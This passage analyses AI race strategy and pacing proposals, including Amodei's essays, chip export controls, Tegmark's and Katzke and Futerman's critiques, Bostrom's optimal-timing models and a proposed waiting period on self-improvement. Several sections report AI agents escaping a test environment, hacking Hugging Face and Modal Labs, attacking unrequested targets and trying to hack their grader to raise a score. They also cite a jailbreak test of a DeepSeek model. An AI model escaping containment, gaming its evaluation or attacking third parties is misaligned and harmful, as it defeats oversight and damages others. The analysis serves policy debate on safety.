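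Amodei also describes a tension in the strategy. A company with the best models has the most influence over the others, but "being ahead also accelerates the field". The premise that entry doesn't hasten AGI is therefore hardest to defend for the leading company. A company further back can still set an example, though he thinks the effect is weaker.

### Whether safety research needs frontier models

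Another reason to be at the frontier is that alignment researchers need capable systems to study. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because models then couldn't act coherently in the world and weren't capable of much deception or manipulation. He compares studying their alignment risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models a gold mine for alignment research and thinks even an extra year or two with them could greatly reduce the danger.

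Researchers can't learn much about deception from a system that can't deceive, but it doesn't follow that a careful company must build one that can. As *Labs should be explicit about why they are building AGI* points out, the need to experiment on big models to align bigger ones justifies building the big models only if bigger ones are coming soon for some other reason. If nobody were going to build the bigger models, nobody would need to align them. So this reason for building first depends on the premise that AGI is coming regardless, and can't replace that premise.

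Researchers need access to frontier models more than they need to own them. Amodei wants every frontier developer to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. That would help, but the developer would still decide what the outsiders may do, and studying how training causes a fault requires training a model. A careful company with its own models can do this research without a rival's permission. Once those models exist, though, researchers can study them, so the need for research isn't a reason to hurry on to more capable ones.

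### The break-even arithmetic

Whether a careful developer does more good by entering the race or staying out can depend on small differences in risk. In an illustrative case, a careless rival carries a 20% risk of disaster if it builds AGI first, and the careful developer carries a 12% risk. If the careful developer stays out, the rival wins and the risk is 20%. If it enters, it has a 25% chance of being first, so the risk falls to 18% (three-quarters of 20% plus one-quarter of 12%). But entry may also raise everyone's risk by speeding up the race, and it helps only if that increase is less than 2 percentage points.

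The careful developer is 8 points safer than its rival, but its entry into the race improves safety by only 2 points because it loses three times out of four. In general, the gain from entering is the chance of being first multiplied by the safety advantage, before counting any haste that entry adds.

The developer could instead stay out and campaign for a worldwide halt. Suppose this raises the chance of a halt by h compared with entering, and that a halt removes the risk. The risk if the developer abstains is then 20% × (1 − h). Abstaining is better once h exceeds 10% if entering causes no extra haste, or once h exceeds 5% if entering adds one percentage point to everyone's risk.

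These thresholds move a lot when the assumptions change:

| Assumptions | Entry helps only if d is below | With d = 0, abstention is better if h exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 2 points | 10% |
| The careful developer has a 50% chance of being first | 4 points | 20% |
| The careful developer's risk is really 18% | 0.5 points | 2.5% |
| Rivals copy its practices, which cuts their risk to 16% | 5 points | 25% |

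The bottom row shows why the race to the top matters so much to Anthropic's case. Making the rivals 4 points safer does more good than winning a quarter of the time, because the rivals usually win. The row above shows the danger of self-deception. A founder who thinks their company is 8 points safer than its rival, when it is only 2 points safer, will think entry does four times as much good as it does.

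Entry can also make the rival more dangerous. Suppose that the careful developer hires away the rival's best safety researchers, and the rival's risk rises from 20% to 23%. The total risk after entry is then 20.25%, slightly higher than the 20% without entry, even if AGI arrives no sooner. A company that splits off from another AI company, as Anthropic did from OpenAI, has to take this possibility seriously.

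A builder might reply that h is zero or even negative, because a company with leading models has more influence over legislators than an abstainer does. That is plausible for safety rules in general but less so for a halt, since a company that makes its money from frontier models is unlikely to campaign for one, and Amodei opposes the idea.

A start-up is very unlikely to raise the chance of a worldwide halt by ten percentage points just by staying out of the race to build AGI. For a company, then, the question is mostly how much its entry would speed up or worsen the race. But a worldwide halt is impossible without the United States, so its refusal to build AGI could easily change the odds by more than ten points.

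### The democratic lead

Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* proposes that a coalition of democracies gain a clear advantage in powerful AI, even a temporary one, by securing its supply chain, "scaling quickly", and blocking or delaying its adversaries' access to chips. The coalition would then use AI for military superiority and offer a share of the benefits to countries that support it. Amodei hopes the coalition's adversaries would eventually find it better to stop competing and accept the offer. Tegmark (2024) quotes this passage at length in *The Hopium Wars*.

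The case for a democratic country building first includes a reason that the case for a careful company lacks. Even if every country were equally likely to lose control of AGI, a dictatorship that kept control could use it to repress its own people and dominate others. In his June essay, Amodei imagines a country with 100 million AI geniuses that assigns 10 million to military strategy, 10 million to designing weapons and so on. He thinks fighting that country with AI three years out of date could be like sending medieval swordsmen against Second World War marines.

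Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, reasoned similarly in his 2024 essay Situational Awareness. He wrote that superintelligence would give a "decisive military advantage", perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons, and he wanted the United States and its allies to have it first. Later that year the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that it fund a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI.

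By 2026 Amodei was emphasising the coalition more than speed. Members would share chips freely and defend one another, but they would have to reject AI-powered repression at home. The coalition would start with democracies and admit any other country that met its standards, ideally the whole world. The Decoder called this Cold War logic. The comparison is reasonable, since the plan isolates rival states by controlling what they can buy, but the coalition would be more open to new members than a military bloc usually is.

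### Chip controls

A country can widen its lead by moving faster or by slowing its rival down. US export controls are meant to slow China down by forbidding the sale to it of the most advanced AI chips and some of the equipment for making them. In *2028* (2026), Anthropic expects the controls to work because companies in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands dominate the supply chain, and without the best chipmaking machines China can't produce advanced chips in sufficient quantity or quality. With fewer chips, researchers train smaller models and run fewer experiments, so they find fewer ways to use the chips they have.

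Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Even so, Anthropic thought in May 2026 that American models were at least several months ahead of Chinese ones, a small lead given the difference in computing power. It attributes the small lead to Chinese talent and two kinds of evasion. Chinese companies get American chips through smugglers or rent them in foreign data centres, which current export controls allow because they cover the sale of chips but not remote use. Chinese labs also create thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models, then train their own models to imitate those outputs, a practice called distillation.

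Anthropic believes closing these gaps could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, which would give democracies time to set rules. If the two countries are nearly level instead, it expects developers to release models before testing them properly and governments to avoid safety rules for fear of falling behind. Critics say the controls will push China to build a better chip industry of its own. Anthropic answers that China was already spending heavily on chips years before the controls began and has made little progress with the hardest parts.

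The political support for this plan is uncertain. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* reported in January 2026 that China had approved purchases of more than 400,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips, and that a congressional bill to tighten control over chip sales was in limbo, with the Trump administration opposed to it. Shakeel Hashim, who wrote the article, also complained that Amodei warns about undemocratic countries with large data centres while letting such countries invest in Anthropic. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the controls because they weaken its Chinese competitors, which is a reason to check its figures, though it doesn't make them wrong.

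Anthropic also needs to show that American developers are more careful than Chinese ones. It reports that only 3 of the 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations by 2025. In a US government test that used a common trick for bypassing safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. These figures support the claim about misuse better than the claim about control. In 2026, a swarm of AI agents belonging to OpenAI, an American company, attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei says that less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

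Chip controls also weaken the case for hurrying. If they keep China one or two years behind, the United States can slow down without losing its lead. American developers have more reason to fear China if the controls fail, but much less time to spend on safety. Amodei now wants to slow development and keep the controls, which is more coherent than keeping them while scaling quickly.

### Tegmark's suicide race

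Tegmark calls the plan for democracies to take the lead the "entente delusion". He thinks that if the West races, China almost certainly will too, and that both will cut corners to win. An arms race leaves the winner better off than the loser, but he calls the race to AGI a suicide race, in which both sides lose massively if either one finishes, because he expects someone to build AGI before anyone knows how to control it.

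He gives several reasons for this expectation. Most alignment work on language models had trained them not to say bad things, which he compares to training a committed Nazi never to reveal his views. The first AGI will probably combine a language model with memory, databases and other software, and he considers research on controlling such systems primitive. He challenges anyone who disagrees to publish a plan. He argues that competition doesn't excuse a company from publishing, because it would rather lose to a rival with a controlled AGI than see an uncontrolled one take over. This is a good argument against secrecy about safety methods, but commenters replied that researchers had already published rough plans. Like Aguirre, Tegmark wants numerical guarantees, but one commenter thought these unnecessary when several imperfect safeguards could back each other up.

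The same commenter thought the real disagreement was over which disaster is more likely, and guessed that Amodei fears permanent authoritarian rule considerably more than loss of control. According to a further comment, the chance of permanent authoritarian rule through AGI is the chance that people keep control of it, multiplied by the chance of authoritarian rule if they do. Amodei and Tegmark could agree about the second number and still disagree because of the first. Someone who gives people a 90% chance of keeping control should care a great deal about which country wins, while someone who gives them a 10% chance should think it matters in only one case out of ten.

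Tegmark answered that building AGI without a convincing plan to control it would be crazy even for someone who fears tyranny much more than extinction. That is too strong, because such a person could reasonably accept some risk of losing control if China were likely to win the race and an American project would prevent it. His answer works only if China also sees that racing is suicidal and holds back. He thinks China's leaders worry about extinction from AI more than Western leaders do, though the commenter found his evidence weak.

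His alternative relies less on trust than most proposals do. Each country would protect its own citizens by requiring AI developers to prove their products safe, as it already does with drugs and aircraft. AGI would fail the test until someone learned to control it. The United States and China would then have a motive to align their rules and to press other countries to adopt them. Joy admired similar reasoning in America's decision to give up biological weapons.

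Another commenter asked Tegmark what he would do if China plainly refused to cooperate and went for AGI as fast as it could. The commenter thought the United States could then only try to get there first, or hold back and hope that China changed course. The commenter didn't think the evidence showed that the world was in this position, and noted that many people have an incentive to say it is. This is a sensible way to use the build-first argument, because it makes racing a last resort and requires governments to attempt an agreement before claiming that none is possible.

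### The Manhattan trap

Tegmark's argument depends on pessimism about control. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) try not to rely on it. They accept for the sake of argument, as advocates of an American project believe, that the first country with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage and that governments are rational and know this. They then argue that these beliefs make a race extremely dangerous.

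One danger is war. A decisive advantage over China or Russia would have to include the ability to defeat its nuclear deterrent, so each would see an American project as a threat to its existence. Katzke and Futerman, like Aguirre, expect such a rival to consider attacking data centres and chip factories before the project finishes. They add that China keeps pace if its spies can steal the model, but has more reason to attack if security is good enough to stop them. Taiwan makes many of the chips that both countries want, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would make a crisis over the island more likely to turn into a war.

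Katzke and Futerman think that China might not attack if it expected to win the race. But then the race would be very close, and neither country would have time to spare for safety. This is a serious problem for the build-first argument, because a lead big enough to leave time for safety may also be big enough to alarm the rival into attacking. The strategy could still work, since a rival might not know how far behind it was, or might decide that losing the race was better than starting a nuclear war.

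The second danger is losing control of the AI systems. Katzke and Futerman don't estimate how likely this is in general. They say one country can get decisively ahead only if its systems improve extremely fast, because rivals would catch up or interfere if progress were slow. Such fast improvement also gives engineers the least time to develop new methods of control.

The third danger is that winning the race would destroy the free society it was supposed to protect. A system that could defeat every foreign army would also give the few people who controlled it a decisive advantage over the rest of the United States, and would make a coup much easier. This makes it harder to rely on the wisdom of America's founders to preserve a free and varied society, as Aschenbrenner hoped to do. Katzke and Futerman argue that a race increases the danger because the government would have to build the system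 quickly, in secret and without consulting the public. Amodei, who shares some of this concern, wants courts or a legal panel to be able to switch off autonomous weapons, and thinks that neither governments nor companies can safely have sole charge of powerful AI. A country would need such checks in place before it won.

One reply to Katzke and Futerman is that neither country has to win decisively. Anthropic says the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line, and that the United States and China are in a continuing contest for advantage. If so, China would have less reason to launch a desperate attack. But there would also be less reason to fear that China could permanently dominate everyone by getting ahead, and Amodei's comparison to marines and swordsmen would be a poor one. Anthropic also argues that talks with China on AI safety go best when the United States is well ahead. A strong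 position helps in many negotiations, but China may not want to sign an agreement that freezes it in second place.

Katzke and Futerman give an example in which a government that cares only about national survival would build. In it, the United States believes it has a 10% chance of losing control if it develops superintelligence. If it doesn't, there is a 20% chance that China will, and the United States considers a Chinese victory as bad as an uncontrolled system. Building is the better choice because 10% is less than 20%. The result changes if an agreement with inspections reduces the chance of a Chinese project to 5%. It also changes without an agreement if the United States counts the other two dangers, war and a coup. Adding a 6% chance of each, both invented figures, brings the risk from building to about 22%, which is more than the 20% risk from refraining.

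Katzke and Futerman call the situation a trust dilemma, meaning that each country would prefer not to build as long as it is confident the other won't. They conclude that even far from perfect inspections could give each country enough confidence. This depends on both governments taking the dangers about equally seriously. If Chinese leaders thought they had only a 1% chance of losing control and that victory would make China permanently secure, they might want to build superintelligence even if they knew the United States had stopped.

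## The case that delay costs lives

The calculations so far have treated a world without AGI as free of risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom objects that about 170,000 people die every day, and that superintelligence might be able to save most of them. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Bostrom replies in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that one could equally say everyone dies if nobody builds it.

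Bostrom compares humanity deciding whether to build superintelligence to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. He prefers this to the comparison some writers make with Russian roulette, because people who refuse to play Russian roulette are safe. The patient may die during surgery, but without it there is a small risk of death every day, and these risks add up. Waiting for a better surgeon can make sense, but not if the disease is likely to kill the patient first.

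Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive now, an approach philosophers call a person-affecting view. He also leaves out stranger considerations, such as the moral status of digital minds. He assumes that superintelligence, if it goes well, would cure diseases and reverse ageing. He doesn't define AGI and superintelligence precisely, because his argument doesn't depend on the boundary between them.

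### The simplest case

Suppose a person can expect to live L0 more years without superintelligence and L1 more years with it. If building it at once has a probability x of killing everyone immediately, the person's expected remaining life is (1 − x) × L1. This is more than L0 whenever x is below 1 − L0/L1.

Bostrom sets L0 at 40 years, which is roughly the world's life expectancy of 73 minus its median age of a little over 30. For L1, he assumes everyone would have the same yearly chance of dying as a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country, about 0.07%. At that constant rate, people would live about 1,400 years on average. The limit on x is then 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

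This doesn't show that a 97% chance of extinction is acceptable. At 96%, the average person could expect 56 more years instead of 40, but in 24 cases out of 25 everyone would die immediately. Few people would take that gamble. Bostrom himself says that few would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately, and his later models give less weight to each extra year of life. The calculation also compares launching now with never launching, although people could usually launch later.

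### When waiting makes the launch safer

Bostrom next assumes that safety research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year. He also assumes that people have an average of 40 years left to live, so each person has a 2.5% chance of dying in any year of waiting.

Suppose that a launch today has a 20% chance of disaster and that research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. Waiting a year lowers the risk from 20% to 18%, a gain of 2 percentage points. But each person has a 2.5% chance of dying during that year, and those who die miss out on a long life in the 80% of cases where the launch would have worked. The expected loss is therefore also about 2 points. Since the gain and the loss are nearly equal, there is little reason to wait, and the best delay is only 8 months.

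The exact formula for the best delay, in years, is:

t = (1/r) × ln[p0(m0 + r) / (m0 − m1)]

Here p0 is the risk of launching today, m0 and m1 are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and r is the rate of safety progress, which equals −ln(1 − g) if research removes a share g of the risk each year. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch at once. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these delays, among others:

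| Risk removed each year | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | At once | At once | At once | 14.3 years |
| 10% | At once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The longest delays are justified when safety research moves at a moderate pace, or when the initial risk is extremely high. Fast research soon removes most of the risk, so there is no need to wait long, while very slow research usually reduces the risk too little to justify the deaths that occur during the wait.

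The delays are short partly because, in the model, launching is worthwhile even when the risk is high. If research removes 10% of the risk each year, the best time to launch is when the chance of killing everyone has fallen to about 19%. This is true whether the risk starts at 20% or 80%, though a higher starting risk means a longer wait.

These delays are also short because the model's death rate is too high. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, which is less than 0.8% of the world's population, while the model uses 2.5%. The model spreads deaths evenly over time, but most deaths happen in old age, so the average person can have 40 years left and still be very unlikely to die next year. Putting 0.8% into the formula raises the best delay in the 20% example from 8 months to about 11 years. The true figure would be somewhat lower, because the people now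 alive would age during the wait.

Bostrom also considers people who care less about the distant future. If each year of life counts 3% less than the year before, 1,400 years are worth about 33 years in present terms, and 40 years about 18. The limit in the simplest case then falls from 97% to 44%. It rises to 72% if life after superintelligence is twice as good as life now.

He concludes that such changes don't overturn the basic result, and this is true if safety research is fast. With a 50% starting risk and research that halves the risk each year, the best delay is between three and four years in all his main variants. But if research removes only 1% of the risk each year, the best choice is to launch at once in the basic model and to wait 29 years with discounting. Making later life twice as good brings the answer back to launching at once, and giving less weight to each extra year changes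 it to a delay of about four years. These models therefore offer little guidance to someone who expects slow progress on safety.

### Pausing once AGI exists

Bostrom advises "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning reaching AGI quickly and then pausing before deploying it widely. He expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI exists, because researchers can then study the real system and use it in their work. Progress would slow again once they had solved the easier problems.

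In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away and researchers remove 5% of the risk each year until it arrives. They then work at a rate of 70% a year for about four months and 25% for another year, before dropping back to 5% and eventually 2%. The first 16 months after AGI arrives cut the remaining risk by almost half. The best pause after AGI arrives depends on how dangerous a launch would be today:

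- 20% risk: 9 months
- 50% risk: 16 months
- 80% risk: 2.2 years
- 99% risk: 5.7 years

If developers could also reach AGI sooner, the model's best plan is often to do so. With a 20% or 50% risk in this scenario, the best plan is to reach AGI immediately and launch it after about 16 months, which is 3.7 years before it would otherwise have existed. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent. His reading fits many of the model's results, though Bostrom says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

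The burst of safety progress is an assumption, since nobody has had an AGI to study. The assumption resembles Amodei's claim that current models are a gold mine for alignment research. It may be wrong if the new system can deceive the people studying it, or if they can't contain it during the pause.

Bostrom also models imperfect safety tests, in which a system with a 20% chance of causing disaster passes four times out of five. In the five-year scenario, when nobody knows the starting risk, these tests lengthen the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lower the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. The benefit comes from launching sooner after good results and later after bad ones, so it disappears if a developer ignores the results.

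Some pauses could do more harm than good. A pause that comes too early may seem pointless and make people less willing to pause later. Research may move to secret or military projects, or better chips and algorithms may accumulate and cause a dangerous jump in ability when the pause ends. A temporary ban might also become permanent because officials keep finding reasons to extend it. Bostrom sees fewer of these problems when the leading developer uses up its lead working on safety, but he says any lead is now only a few months. His advice thus requires developers to race to AGI and then stop when their competitors are close behind.

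### The young and the old

People with little time left should generally want an earlier launch than people with longer to live. For example, someone with a constant 12.5% chance of dying each year will live eight more years on average. If launching today carries a 50% risk of disaster and research removes a tenth of that risk each year, waiting a year makes disaster about 5 percentage points less likely. But there is about a 6% chance (half of 12.5%) that this person would die during that year and miss a launch that would have worked, so they should want to launch now.

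Bostrom expects people's yearly chance of dying after superintelligence to match that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country today. Waiting a year barely reduces such a 20-year-old's expected lifespan, so they should want to wait for even a small improvement in safety. People who are poor or miserable have less to lose from a disaster and more to gain from a better life, so on this reasoning they should prefer an earlier date.

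Many policy analysts give extra weight to helping people who are badly off. Bostrom thinks this would bring the best date forward, because sick and elderly people are worse off and can't wait. One could object that someone who has lived 70 years has had a full life, and that a young person has more to lose. Bostrom replies that extra years seem less valuable in old age mainly because old people are often ill and lonely, which superintelligence might change. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or more, in which over two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The study is good evidence that many old people still value their lives, but it doesn't show that they would risk their grandchildren's lives to extend their own.

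### Other threats to survival

Bostrom also argues that superintelligence could protect humanity from other dangers, for example by countering new biological weapons or helping governments avoid war. Building it creates a one-off risk, whereas many other risks recur every year. Building it is safer than never building it only if the one-off risk is smaller than the risks that would otherwise accumulate.

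Suppose humanity has a 0.1% chance each year of being wiped out by something other than superintelligence. That adds up to about 5% over 50 years and 18% over 200 years. If superintelligence removed all the other risks, a 10% risk from building it would be worth taking to avoid the 18% risk but not the 5% risk.

If people could build artificial general intelligence later, they should also consider how much safer it would be by then. Suppose that launching today carries a 10% risk of human extinction, launching in 50 years carries a 2% risk, and there is a 5% chance that something else destroys humanity during the wait. Humanity then has about a 93% chance of surviving if it waits and a 90% chance if it launches now. If 50 years of research lowers the launch risk only to 7%, the chance of surviving by waiting falls to about 88%, and launching now is better.

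These background risks are much smaller than an individual's risk of dying, so someone who cares only about humanity's survival should wait much longer. In the earlier example with a 20% starting risk and 10% yearly progress, a background risk of 0.1% a year makes the best delay about 29 years instead of 8 months, by which time the risk at launch has fallen to about 1%.

In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He found that it is rational for selfish actors who care about their own survival to take even larger risks. Sharing safety techniques may not always make extinction less likely, since a selfish developer might use them to launch sooner.

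Some of the accumulating risks come from AI itself. Bostrom worries that systems just short of AGI could spread biological weapons or cause a major war, and he sees this as a reason to keep any pause at that stage short. This is a weaker argument against stopping earlier, because stopping before anyone built those systems would avoid the added danger.

### Future generations

Bostrom (2003) reached a very different conclusion when he counted everyone who might ever live. *Astronomical Waste* estimated that every second of delay in colonising the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes our own, loses the potential for more than ten trillion human lives. He still put reducing the risk of extinction ahead of speed, because galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses a tiny part of the future, whereas extinction loses all of it. He calculated that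 lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

The 2026 paper is consistent with Bostrom's earlier work. He had already argued in his 2003 essay that people who care only about those now alive should put more emphasis on speed, because the benefits have to arrive before those people die. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of his 2014 book, includes the same point. The 2026 paper works out that side of the argument in detail and leaves the effects on future generations for a later paper, which he said might never be written.

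Critics replied that leaving out future generations decides the answer in advance. In a discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter argued that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled humanity's survival on tiny chances of immortality. Bostrom had already said there that he wouldn't argue that the person-affecting view is correct, but that it could be part of a more plausible view. Another commenter defended the person-affecting view as closer to how people behave, since they spend much more on themselves and their families than on the distant future. But people who care less about future generations than about their own families can still care a great deal whether future generations exist.

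Even a modest concern for future people makes the optimal delay much longer. A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* reran the basic model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. With a 20% starting risk and 10% yearly progress, the optimal delay rose from 8 months to 11 years. The people who waited could still expect about 1,000 more years of life, and the risk of extinction at launch fell from about 19% to 6%. But at the model's death rate, about a quarter of the people now alive would die during the wait.

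### Extinction and consent

Bostrom's models treat extinction as the loss of everyone's remaining years. In these models, it would be equally bad if the same people died separately, lost the same number of years, and left children who lived on. Jan Kulveit objected on LessWrong that living people also want their children to have happy lives and want the world not to end, an objection that doesn't depend on the interests of anyone unborn. Bostrom agreed that people have such wishes, but thought that concern for children would favour a later launch and concern for parents an earlier one, so the two might roughly cancel out. However, he left the wish for the world to continue out of the calculation, and that wish clearly favours more caution.

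The models also leave out futures worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls the AI. If a disaster were as bad for each person as 1,400 years of good life would be good, the limit in the simplest case would fall from 97% to about 49%.

The comparison with surgery is weakest on consent, because a heart patient can refuse an operation. Bostrom says his analysis could inform whoever makes the decision, but his results imply that no launch date suits everyone.

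### Longer lives without superintelligence

The 1,400-year figure is speculative, but the argument also works with much smaller ones. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 60, the highest acceptable risk in the simplest case would be 33%. If it raised it to 200, the limit would be 80%. In the example with a 20% starting risk, the best delay is about 11 years if people would live 60 more years, 2.5 years if they would live 200, and 8 months if they would live 1,400. The argument for speed therefore depends on superintelligence largely defeating ageing, which is much harder than curing a few diseases.

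It also depends on nobody defeating ageing by other means. Bostrom accepts that the prospect of an anti-ageing treatment could justify a much longer delay. If people became confident that ageing would slow by 90% within five years, he thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence, because most people now alive could expect to survive until then. One LessWrong commenter complained that he never estimates how likely such a treatment is. Bostrom has some reason to doubt that one would come quickly, since progress against ageing has been slow and new drugs need long trials. But Aguirre's proposal to use narrow AI tools for medicine would help, because any lives those tools saved would mean fewer deaths during the wait for AGI.

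## The case for slowing down without stopping

Supporters of pacing accept that some people will die because of the delay. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He still wants companies to improve their models more slowly, because he thinks safety work is falling behind and an extra year or two of it could greatly reduce the danger. If he is right, pacing makes sense even by Bostrom's calculation, in which a delay of 2.6 years is justified if the risk starts at 20% and research halves it every year.

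Under pacing, as Amodei describes it, companies would take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and outsiders would confirm that they had done so. Supporters oppose stopping altogether because they want AI's benefits, fear authoritarian states, and need AI for defence. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, says the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is that people will need powerful, aligned AI to secure infrastructure and protect against rogue agents (reproduced in Willison, 2026). He adds that this mustn't become an excuse for recklessness. The argument is weaker if everyone slows down together, because attackers' models would then improve more slowly too.

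### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the breach unsettled even Sam Altman, who said developers might have to pace AI to give society time to "harden" against its new abilities.

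The letter opens with the prospect of automated AI research. The leading companies believe they could be close to it, and nobody can predict exactly how much it would speed up progress. The signatories want the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) describes the tools as a means of slowing down if that ever becomes necessary. The signatories didn't ask any company to slow down immediately.

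This letter asks for much less than the 2023 letter did, which helps explain why OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, called it the most important open letter in years and wrote that such broad support made him more hopeful about humanity's survival. The companies' support is weak grounds for hope, since they gave up nothing by endorsing the letter. But the request was useful, because inspectors, measurements and agreements take time to prepare, and governments that wait until they need them may be too late.

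### Amodei's three steps

Amodei went further in September, arguing that the slowdown should start immediately. The first of his two reasons was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were getting better at helping to build their successors. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, later found that Anthropic's systems were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Business Standard.

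His second reason was the attack on Hugging Face. The agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the program that graded them. The attack did little damage, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable and equally misaligned swarm could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That forecast is speculative, but the incident shows that agents could already coordinate on attacks nobody had requested.

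He proposed three steps:

1. Embedded evaluators. Outside evaluators, such as METR, would have the same sort of continuing access to a company as its employees. They would check whether it kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine its training methods as well as its finished models. Banking has a precedent, since some regulators place supervisors inside banks.
2. Democratic coordination. Frontier developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Governments would have to help, because some of this coordination is legally difficult. Competition law, for example, often forbids rivals to agree to hold back their products.
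3. Global coordination. The United States and other democracies would seek agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as this is possible, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance. In Amodei's November essay, this becomes cooperation with China on safety while keeping the export controls on chips.

The steps needn't happen in this order. Anthropic committed to the first without waiting for anyone else, and has since begun working with embedded evaluators. The first step makes the other two easier, because a company has little reason to trust its rivals' promises to go slowly if nobody can see inside their laboratories. The second is meant to stop cautious companies from losing out to careless domestic rivals, and the third extends the same protection to countries.

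### Five principles for a law

On 30 November, Amodei turned the plan into an outline for legislation. It would apply only to frontier companies. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* sets out its five principles:

1. Risk assessment. A company would assess alignment, monitoring and security whenever it began to train a new frontier model or use one internally, and not just before release. It would also have to report serious incidents.
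2. Testing and auditing. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators could block a model's release, its training or its use inside the company.
3. Embedded evaluators. Every frontier company would have to admit them.
4. A speed limit on self-improvement. A much more capable new model would have to wait before it could help to develop the next one.
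5. Pacing. A qualified agency would set thresholds of capability, and regulators could block a model that crossed one without a matching improvement in safety.

The emphasis on internal use matters because a company can speed up its research with a model it never sells, and laws that apply only when a model is released would miss this. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but Business Standard points out that neither limits how quickly models may improve themselves.

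Amodei wants compliance to be compulsory, as it is in aviation and medicine, because a single company that ignored the rules could endanger the public. Under his proposal, states could adopt stricter laws than the federal one, and a company that obeyed the law would still be liable for harm caused by its carelessness. Mowshowitz strongly agrees with both points in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026).

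The fifth principle is the least developed. Amodei prefers capability thresholds to limits on computing power, but proposes no values for them. An agency would also have to decide how much safer a model must be to make up for being, say, twice as good at hacking. Without an answer, the same law could permit or forbid almost everything.

### The waiting period

The speed limit is the most concrete of the five principles. Amodei would let AI assist with AI research, but wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which no human is involved. He proposes an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. During that time, developers could use the new model for safety work but not to advance the next frontier model. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei compares the wait to a control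 rod in a nuclear reactor because it is meant to keep a self-reinforcing process from accelerating out of control.

Suppose, for example, that a company needs eight months to build its next model, and that each new model halves the time needed for the one after. Work on the next model stops during a three-month wait.

| Model | Finished with no wait | Finished with a three-month wait |
|---|---|---|
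| First | Month 8 | Month 8 |
| Second | Month 12 | Month 15 |
| Third | Month 14 | Month 20 |
| Fourth | Month 15 | Month 24 |
| Fifth | Month 15.5 | Month 27.5 |

The wait keeps the gap between models at three months or more, however good the models become. Without it, the gaps would keep shrinking, and in theory an unlimited number of models would arrive before month 16. A fixed delay therefore matters little at first, when building a model takes most of a year, but a great deal later, when building one takes days.

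The company would keep doing research with its older model during the wait, so it would lose less time than the table suggests. But the new model still couldn't help build a better research assistant until its own wait was over. With a 90-day wait, there could be about four such rounds a year, and with a 60-day wait about six.

The wait limits the number of rounds, but not how much the models improve in each. A company could make bigger jumps, which would be harder to study. It could also avoid the wait by making many improvements too small to trigger it, unless the law compared each model with the last one to complete a wait. The exemption for safety work is another difficulty, because research that makes a model follow instructions better often makes it more useful too.

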